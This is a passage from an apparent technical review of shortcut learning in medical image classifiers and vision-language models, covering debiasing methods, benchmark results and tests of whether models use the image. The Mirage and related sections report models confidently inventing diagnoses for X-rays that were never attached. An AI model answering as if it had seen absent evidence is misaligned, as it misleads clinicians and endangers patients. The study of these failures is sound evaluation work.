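Sometimes a hospital can correct the scores without retraining the model. Dockès and colleagues note that if a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same, Bayes' rule can adjust the predicted probabilities. The same rule works separately for each scanner. At the first hospital, the model that uses the scanner gives a patch a score of 84% on a portable scan and 25% on a fixed one. Multiplying the odds for each score by the ratio of new to old pneumonia odds for that scanner turns both scores into 69%. This correction leaves the first hospital's scores unchanged, but the second hospital must know how common pneumonia is among the patients scanned on each of its machines. It also can't help a network that learned to recognise the scanner but learned little about lungs.

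### Removing the confounder from the representation

Reweighting changes what the network can gain from recognising the scanner. Adversarial training tries to stop it from recognising the scanner at all, as follows:

1. An encoder, the main part of the network, turns each image into a representation, z.
2. One classifier predicts the disease from z, and an opposing classifier predicts the scanner from z.
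3. The opposing classifier learns to predict the scanner as well as it can.
4. The encoder learns to help the disease classifier and hinder its opponent. It minimises the disease loss minus λ times the scanner loss, where λ is a number that sets how much the scanner matters.

If adversarial training succeeds, no classifier can predict the confounder from the encoder's features better than chance. In practice, the classifier used in training may fail while the features still contain information about the confounder that a different classifier could detect.

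A split representation gives the confounder a place of its own. The encoder's output has two parts, z₁ and z₂. One classifier predicts the disease from z₁, and another predicts the scanner from z₂. The training loss combines both classification losses with a penalty for statistical dependence between the two parts:

loss = classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Developers use only the classifier trained on z₁ for diagnosis. The methods differ in their choice of D. Distance correlation measures whether pairs of images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Mutual information measures how much information z₁ contains about z₂, but another network has to estimate it throughout training. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the distributions of z₁ and z₂ differ.

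Müller and Berens compared these methods on three datasets. On CheXpert X-rays, the task was to detect pleural effusion and the confounder was the patient's sex. On retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The third dataset was simpler and contained handwritten digits with thick or thin strokes. In all three, they selected training images so that the confounder matched the label 95% of the time.

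They tested each model on the dataset's usual test images and on a reversed set, in which the combinations that were rare in training made up 95% of the images. They also measured leakage by trying to predict the confounder from the part of the representation used for diagnosis, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The first four results columns are for effusion.

| Method | AUC, usual | AUC, reversed | Sex recovered | Minutes to train | Drusen AUC, reversed |
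|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 | 0.97 |
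| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 | 0.82 |

For effusion, rebalancing alone did about as well as anything else and took the least time of the methods shown. On the reversed images, its AUC of 0.84 was well within the variation between repeated runs of the two best methods. For drusen, combining rebalancing with distance correlation seems to have helped, although the results of rebalancing alone also varied a lot between runs. Mutual information performed well on all three datasets but was slow, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with one minute for ordinary training.

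Distance correlation barely improved on ordinary training for effusion until the researchers also rebalanced the data. This makes sense because if sex matches effusion in 95% of the training images, any features that predict effusion also predict sex, so the penalty discourages the network from detecting the disease. Rebalancing removes that conflict. By the same reasoning, mutual information should also have struggled without rebalancing, but it didn't, and the reason is unclear.

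On the retinal scans, MMD with rebalancing left the confounder 96% recoverable, more than ordinary training did. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it doesn't measure dependence between z₁ and z₂. As they define it, the penalty is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other.

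Leakage doesn't reliably predict harm. After rebalancing alone, sex could still be predicted from z₁ 67% of the time, but the AUC on the reversed images was almost as high as for methods that left hardly any trace of sex. A network can encode a trait without using it, as the X-ray studies of race and sex also found.

The rise from 0.79 to 0.88 on the usual images is consistent with the proof that removing information can't improve accuracy, because those images lacked the training data's 95% match between sex and effusion and so already tested the models under changed conditions. None of the three test sets had that match, and one had no correlation between sex and effusion, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy these methods lose when the test data resemble the training data. On such data, sex alone would give an AUC of up to 0.95, so a model that ignores sex would probably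 do worse than one that uses it.

The benefit also depended on how strong the correlation was. For the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of the training images. For drusen, improvements began at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 in AUC at 98%. Several methods already helped with effusion at 70 to 85%. But above 90%, where a remedy was most needed, adversarial training without rebalancing got worse on effusion.

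All these methods require a record of the confounder for the training images. The benchmark's networks also used unusually small representations, with only two numbers in each part. Larger representations might retain more of the disease signal, but they would also have more room to encode the confounder.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 40 fixed-scanner patients with pneumonia hardly matter among 2,000 images. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, divides the images into groups, usually one for each combination of diagnosis and confounder. It then minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average:

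minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives this objective and compares it with other methods that rely on group labels. During training, the algorithm tracks each group's loss and keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest losses, whereas reweighting uses fixed weights. The groups can also be hospitals. Dockès and colleagues describe work in which researchers minimised the loss at the hospital where it was highest, or penalised differences in loss between hospitals.

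*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) tested worst-group training on chest X-rays in which an artefact was correlated with pneumonia. The researchers generated altered images that changed each classifier's diagnosis. The area around the artefact changed substantially in the images for the ordinary classifier but hardly at all in those for the worst-group classifier, which suggests that worst-group training had mostly removed the shortcut.

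The need for group labels is a serious obstacle in medicine. Izmailov and colleagues wanted to compare methods on pneumothorax images with and without chest drains, but they couldn't use worst-group training because the training images in the NIH archive had no drain labels. Some methods avoid the need for group labels by training an ordinary model, collecting the images it gets wrong and giving those images more weight in a second round of training. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that such methods improve accuracy in the worst group, but less than methods that use group labels. In clinical data, the misclassified images may include many with wrong labels, and the second round would then teach the network those mistakes.

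### Retraining only the last layer

An ordinary network may have learned to detect the disease and simply give the shortcut too much weight. In that case, developers could leave most of the network alone. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a method based on this idea:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
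3. Collect a small set of images in which every combination of diagnosis and confounder is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on that set.

Only the small set needs a record of the confounder, and training a single layer takes little computing time. At the hypothetical hospital, the rarest combination has 40 images, so a balanced set could have 160, with 40 from each of the four combinations.

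Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to find out why worst-group training works. On a standard test with pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ordinary training got 68.8% right in the worst group and worst-group training got 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the other scored 90%. The ordinary network had therefore learned to recognize the birds about as well, but had relied too much on the background.

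Across their six datasets, no specialised training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after last-layer retraining. This included the pneumothorax images, where they measured AUC separately for patients with and without drains and took the lower value. But the only alternative they could test on those images gave more weight to the rarer diagnosis and ignored drains, so the result is weak evidence of how worst-group training would have performed on them.

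Le and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to skin photographs from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby. None of the malignant ones did, so the researchers had to add patches digitally to malignant images. They then retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of 240 images and measured accuracy in each group.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
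|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 96% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65% | 99% |
| All | 90% | 87% |

The retrained model missed far fewer cancers, but its false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch rose from 6% to 22%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to prevent one missed cancer.

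The improvement probably did not come from removing a shortcut. If the original model had treated patches as evidence of a benign lesion, adding them to malignant images should have lowered the model's accuracy, but accuracy was about the same with and without a patch. Retraining seems instead to have lowered the threshold for calling a lesion malignant, likely because half of the images in the balanced set were malignant, compared with only 12% of the original training images.

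After retraining, the model was also more accurate on both benign and malignant images with patches. It may have learned a new shortcut, distinguishing the real patches on benign images from the ones pasted onto malignant images.

Le and colleagues also examined individual units in the network. Some responded only to patches, and retraining gave these units a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only change the weight of such a unit, so it can't separate the two signals. The researchers used activation maps to identify what each unit responded to, and these maps may be inaccurate.

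Retraining also fails if the network discarded the useful feature before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore uses balanced data to select features from every layer.

### Adding counterfactual images

When a combination is rare, developers can also generate the missing images. Xing and colleagues did this for effusion and the direction of the X-ray beam. In their most biased training set, 664 of 820 images taken from back to front showed an effusion, compared with 31 of 5,084 taken from front to back. They used a generative model to redraw every image in the other view and kept its effusion label. The combined training set then shows each patient once in each view, so the view no longer predicts effusion.

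As in their test for the shortcut, the researchers redrew test images in the other view and measured the change rate, the share of predictions that crossed the 50% cut-off. They compared counterfactual images with two simpler remedies, duplicating images from the rare combinations and applying ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. These are the results under the strongest bias:

| Training data | Change rate | AUC on real images |
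|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.593 | 0.703 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.468 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary alterations | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| Counterfactual images added | 0.115 | 0.712 |

The change rate of 0.115 was close to the 0.085 that the same method gave without the added bias. The AUCs on real images were too similar to distinguish the methods, so lowering the change rate did not measurably reduce AUC. Without the added bias, AUC was also about the same with counterfactual images (0.852) as with untreated data (0.841).

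These results again don't show how much performance a model loses without the shortcut if the correlation persists. In the most biased training set, predicting the label from the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.96. The untreated model relied heavily on the view but had an AUC of only 0.703 on the real test images, so those images probably did not have the same correlation.

A poor classifier can also have a low change rate, since a model that never reports an effusion would have a rate of zero. The rate is meaningful only alongside the AUC, and it also depends on how well the generator preserves the effusion. Xing and colleagues used different versions of their generator for training and testing, so that a classifier couldn't achieve a low change rate just by learning patterns specific to one generator. However, the two versions share a basic design and may share faults.

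The comparison with duplication somewhat favours the generator, because duplication could only reuse the 31 front-to-back images with an effusion, whereas the researchers built the generator from a model pretrained on another archive. The small number of images may also help explain why rebalancing did so much better in Müller and Berens' benchmark, which drew on an archive of 100,000 training images and probably had many more exceptions to the shortcut.

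The method requires a record of the view and relies on a causal model. Xing and colleagues assume that view, effusion, sex and age cause the image, and that everything else about the image is independent of those four. To redraw an image, the generator infers this remainder, changes the view and rebuilds the image with the remainder unchanged.

The assumption fails if an unrecorded variable affects both the view and the image. Suppose staff usually image patients with heart failure from front to back. The generator could then learn to change signs of heart failure along with the view, even though the edit appears to change only the view. The researchers can't rule this out from the data. They did check whether the inferred remainder was independent of the recorded variables, and it wasn't. In the version of the generator used for training, a simple classifier could predict the original view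 from the remainder with an AUC of 0.967, whereas independence would give 0.5. They argue that the images can be useful anyway, and the change rates support this for the one shortcut they tested.

### When ordinary training is good enough

Flexible models sometimes need no correction. When Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking across age groups, importance weighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse. The flexible model had already learned a rule that held for both age groups, so the weights only added noise. It also did better overall than the linear model. The researchers recommend including an uncorrected model in any comparison.

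Flexible models can still learn shortcuts. In the smoking example, the mix of ages changed, but the relation between the measurements and smoking probably stayed much the same. With a shortcut, the relation between the inputs and the label changes, and a flexible model that has learned the old relation precisely can fail badly, as the ordinary network did on the reversed effusion images.

### Several shortcuts at once

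Most of these experiments involve one known confounder, but a clinical dataset usually has several, and methods that rely on groups then quickly run out of images. With five two-valued confounders, there are 64 combinations of diagnosis and confounders. The 40 fixed-scanner patients with pneumonia would be spread over 16 of them, an average of 2.5 patients each, and some combinations would probably be empty. Reweighting would then give a few patients very large influence, and one mislabelled image might dominate worst-group training. Developers would face the same shortage when assembling a balanced set for last-layer retraining.

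Adversarial and split methods can handle several confounders by adding an adversary or a penalty for each, without counting their combinations. But each addition may remove more of the disease signal, and Müller and Berens leave the case of several confounders for future work. In principle, generated images can fill in combinations that have no real images. Xing and colleagues changed up to four variables at once, and each change succeeded about as often as when they changed only two. They did not test whether classifiers trained on such images avoid several shortcuts.

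Removing one shortcut can also push a network towards another, as one of the researchers who studied knee X-rays warned. Müller and Berens acknowledge that controlling a single confounder doesn't rule this out. After applying any of these methods, developers therefore need to repeat the masking, matching and external tests on the corrected model. Passing the test for the old shortcut isn't enough, because the method trained the model to pass it.

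## Do large pretrained and vision-language models avoid shortcuts?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned one task from one labelled dataset. Foundation models start with broader pretraining, and some also use text. MedCLIP matches images with reports, while other vision-language models answer questions. In the latter, an image encoder converts an X-ray into numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to generate an answer one word at a time. The language model has usually learned from large amounts of text before it receives any images.

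Broad pretraining could plausibly make a model less reliant on image features that identify the hospital. Pretraining without diagnoses can't teach a network to associate one hospital's images with pneumonia. If pretraining includes reports from many hospitals, the link between scanner and disease may differ between hospitals, so no single link would be much help in predicting disease.

However, a pretrained network can retain information about the scanner even if it has never linked that information to a disease. A small classifier using the network's features and trained on one hospital's labels can then learn the link, no matter how many hospitals supplied the pretraining data.

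The earlier results fit this account. Classifiers built on MedCLIP's features seemed to use the scanner's manufacturer to predict pneumothorax. Kim and colleagues built classifiers on six other pretrained networks, and these made little use of sex or race, although the networks encoded both. Pathology foundation models also encode which medical centre an image came from. Pretraining on unlabelled X-rays from several hospitals improved results at other hospitals, so more varied pretraining data probably helps without solving the problem.

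The text given to a vision-language model can provide another shortcut. If most yes-or-no questions in a dataset, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", are about findings that are present, "yes" is usually correct, and a model can learn this without using the X-ray.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, a March 2026 preprint from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and satellite photographs, and sent them to models without the images. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

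The researchers counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. GPT-5 judged all the replies, including its own. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations. The rate was lower in chat interfaces than when the researchers accessed the models through software.

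The preprint also reports that invented diagnoses are biased towards serious disease, but this experiment used only Gemini 3 Pro. Asadi and colleagues asked it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, using a prompt that falsely stated there was one attachment. They found that this false statement makes mirages much more likely. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common replies, but diseases were more common in total. These diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need prompt attention. The experiment shows what could happen if an upload fails and the software still reports an attachment, but not how often this happens in practice.

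### What a score without the image means

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

These percentages make the images look less useful than they are, because they don't account for guessing. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right with images and 60% without. Without images, it keeps 75% of its accuracy but only a third of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

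The preprint gives enough detail to compare three models on two medical benchmarks. Each question has five answer options, so guessing would score 20%. The no-image scores below are calculated from the preprint's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
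| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

The counts don't quite fit the preprint's claim that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and about 37 points higher with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

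When a model scores high without seeing the images, this mainly shows that many of the benchmark's answers can be inferred from the text, by using the patient's history, ruling out implausible options or picking up patterns in how people wrote the questions. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training.

The researchers demonstrated this with a small language model that can't process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and tested it on questions it had not seen. It beat the leading vision-language models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so the result doesn't show that the model has more knowledge of chest X-rays.

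The "cleaned" benchmarks in the table leave out every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remain, but the models answered some of the removed questions correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions by chance.

On the cleaned MicroVQA, the models scored about as well as guessing, but this doesn't prove they can't interpret microscope images. Cleaning keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone, so it removes easy questions and keeps those where the text is misleading. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

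Testing a model without the image can show that it answers when it should ask for the missing file, but not whether it ignores an image it does receive. Similarly, a radiologist might guess a diagnosis correctly from the patient's history and still examine the X-ray.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored it. Even identical answers don't prove that it did, since the text may suggest an answer that the image then confirms. Changing the image is more informative. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), InternVL3-38B gave the same answer, the pituitary gland, with the right image, an unrelated one and a blank one.

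### Swapping the X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient who had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one.

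A perfect reader would keep all its correct answers when the new patient has the same label and change all of them when the new patient has the opposite label. The table omits one of the two text-only systems.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
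| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (no text) | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 did use the image, but when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite correct answer, they kept about half of the answers they had originally got right. RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model with a simple classifier added for each finding, had no text input and so could not rely on text. It answered only the questions about findings, but its answers followed the image more closely than those of any vision-language model.

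The text-only version of MedGemma scored higher than two systems that received the images. It did best on 452 questions where the finding was always present, scoring 91.8% because it nearly always answers "yes". On 1,400 questions with a more even mix, it scored 46.4%. A model with no access to the images would therefore rank very high on a benchmark that covers only findings that are present.

A system can also follow the image without detecting the disease. The replacement X-rays often differed from the originals in view, which can predict disease. For the four systems that used the image, the last two columns of the table differed by 23 to 42 percentage points. Among the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, they differed by 16 to 34 points. Some of the apparent skill may have come from the view, though those questions may also have differed from the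 rest in other ways.

Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, compared with 50 to 73% for the systems. When the systems answered correctly, they were no more confident if the answer depended on the region radiologists had marked than if it didn't, so their confidence didn't show whether they had used the right evidence.

Not every model answers as if it had seen an X-ray when none was provided. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray. When given a photograph of a cat instead, it usually replied that the image showed no chest.

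### Tests of newer commercial models

A related study tested five commercially hosted models on prompts with missing images. According to Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, a promotional article about the researcher, the models gave a diagnosis in 617 of 3,000 calls (about 21%) when the prompt wrongly said an image was attached, but in none of the 19,350 calls that said there was no image. A hospital could therefore prevent many of these errors by having its software check that the image file is present.

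The same study shows that the text of a request can determine the diagnosis. When GPT-5.4 received a request about a white man's chest X-ray, with no image attached, its leading diagnosis was pneumothorax in 54 of 100 calls. When the researchers changed "white" to "Black", the leading diagnosis was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so the model may be reflecting a real difference in prevalence, but that difference is far too small to justify the diagnosis for most Black patients. The experiment doesn't show how much the wording would matter if the model also had the X-ray.

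Other tests measure how well the models read images, but not what they rely on. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate findings on chest X-rays. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for a network built for the task and 80.1% for radiologists. A model that can't locate a finding may still have detected it, but its answer is harder to check.

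The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. Models lose points for confident mistakes and can answer "I don't know" without penalty. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, with 758 points out of 2,000, compared with 988.7 for radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists'. The test didn't swap or remove images, so these scores could include correct answers that the models reached through shortcuts.

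### Heatmaps and average anatomy

Many vision-language models can produce a heatmap with an answer, which seems to show that they used the right part of the image. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested this in a study accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. They compared heatmaps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 with regions that radiologists had marked.

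They also compared the heatmaps with simple templates based on average anatomy, according to the Russian-language article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). A template marks where a finding usually appears and is the same for every patient. Fluid around the lungs, for example, usually collects at the bottom, so a heatmap that always highlights that area will often overlap the right region.

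On typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates, so a model given only the name of the finding could have done as well. When the finding was in an unusual place, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma's localization depended on the image, but the two LLaVA models' did not. This suggests that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma use the X-ray to some extent, which the typical cases could not have revealed.

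Localisation also got worse when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That is possible, but a model that relies on the image itself would also do worse without information about what to locate.

Two radiologists judged the heatmaps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. The researchers think a broader heatmap may be more useful to a doctor, who also wants to check the tissue around an abnormality. However, the heatmap that radiologists find more helpful isn't necessarily the one that better reflects how the model reached its answer.

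Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested that directly by hiding patches of chest X-rays and recording which ones changed the answer. For a heatmap to be faithful, it should highlight those patches, and the model has to use the image. None of the models they tested met both conditions. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. The heatmaps overlapped with the regions radiologists marked no more than with shifted or random ones. This result is more negative than the Hyderabad team's, possibly because that team separated out the unusual cases.

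Other studies suggest that performance depends on the training data and the type of finding. *XBench* (2025) compared seven models that match images with text, and found that those pretrained on chest X-rays agreed better with radiologists than those trained on general images. All seven did worse on small or diffuse lesions. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* reported that eight medical models often failed to base their answers on the relevant region of the image. Earlier work had not found this problem with ordinary photographs.

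Models can also focus on medical devices, as ordinary classifiers do on chest drains. For *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a model that sorts X-rays by urgency. Of these, 27% missed the disease altogether, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads or other devices.

### When the answer is a whole report

A model that writes a full radiology report can also use its own earlier words as a shortcut. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) gives the example of an enlarged heart and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Heart failure often causes both, so a model that has reported an enlarged heart may add oedema even if the X-ray shows none. Oedema is a reasonable guess about the patient, but a doctor will read it as something visible in the image.

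A team at the University at Buffalo tries to prevent this by writing the report one body region at a time. For each region, their method compares the model's predictions for the full X-ray with its predictions for a copy with that region hidden. If the model predicts the same finding for both, the team takes this as a sign that the finding came from the text. The team reports better clinical accuracy than MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. But the method could also suppress a correct finding if signs of it extend beyond the hidden region.

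### Backdoor adjustment for questions and answers

Several recent papers describe these shortcuts as confounding and offer to remove them by causal adjustment. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Causal Inference*, draw two backdoor paths:

- image ← visual confounder → answer
- question ← language confounder → answer

The visual confounder could be an imaging protocol, and the language confounder a common way of phrasing questions. With V for the image, Q for the question and A for the answer, they extend the adjustment formula to:

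P(A | do(V, Q)) ≈ Σ P(A | V, Q, c_v, c_q) × P(c_v) × P(c_q), summed over the values of both confounders.

The formula assumes that the two confounders are independent, although the paper's own motivation is that visual artefacts and question templates often occur together.

As with image classifiers, the meaning of A also matters. If A is the trained model's output, it depends only on the image and the question, so there is no backdoor path to block. If A is the dataset's reference answer, backdoor paths are plausible, because the same people may have selected the images and written both the questions and the answers. The formula then requires suitable confounders, and the ones in the paper don't seem to meet the conditions.

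Xu and colleagues have no record of the confounders, so they represent visual confounders with 64 clusters of image features from regions that show disease, and language confounders with common medical terms. The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for anything the image causes, which includes features computed from it. The paper's examples of visual confounders include cloudy lungs and an enlarged heart, so the adjustment could remove part of the disease signal.

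The weights are also wrong for a backdoor adjustment. They should be the same for every patient, but the network calculates them from each patient's image and question. If it does this by recognising the scanner, for example, the result can revert to the unadjusted prediction.

To handle unrecorded confounders, Xu and colleagues add an instrumental variable, which influences the features used for prediction, is independent of the confounder, and affects the answer only through those features. Researchers usually look for an instrument in the real world, such as a lottery that decides who receives a treatment, but Xu and colleagues use a network to generate one from the dataset's images and text. The same network generates a stand-in for the unknown confounder, and a penalty keeps the instrument independent of the stand-in. The penalty doesn't make the instrument independent of the real confounder,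 which may be very different from the stand-in.

Another penalty discourages any association between the instrument and the answer. This conflicts with the model's main task, which is to predict the answer from features generated by the instrument alone. A valid instrument is also normally associated with the answer through the features.

*Learning to Trim* approximates the confounder with a bank of common image features and gives less weight to image regions that resemble the bank. But common features aren't necessarily misleading, because a typical case of pneumonia also looks like many others. The method multiplies each region's features by a number between one and two, so even the most suspect region keeps at least half the weight of the least suspect one. On one benchmark, reweighting without the bank produced 3.5 of the full method's 4.7-point gain in accuracy, so most of the gain didn't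 depend on an estimate of the confounder.

Both methods are better described as regularisation, which means discouraging a network from fitting the training data in certain ways. Xu and colleagues use that word for one of their penalties. Regularisation can still be useful. Their method raised accuracy from 83.0% to 88.6% on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images. On SLAKE-CP, a version in which the typical answers differ between training and test, it scored 52.9%, compared with 49.2% for the best earlier method they list. SLAKE-CP may be harder for other reasons, but if the method had blocked the path through typical answers, it would probably not score 36 points lower there than on SLAKE.
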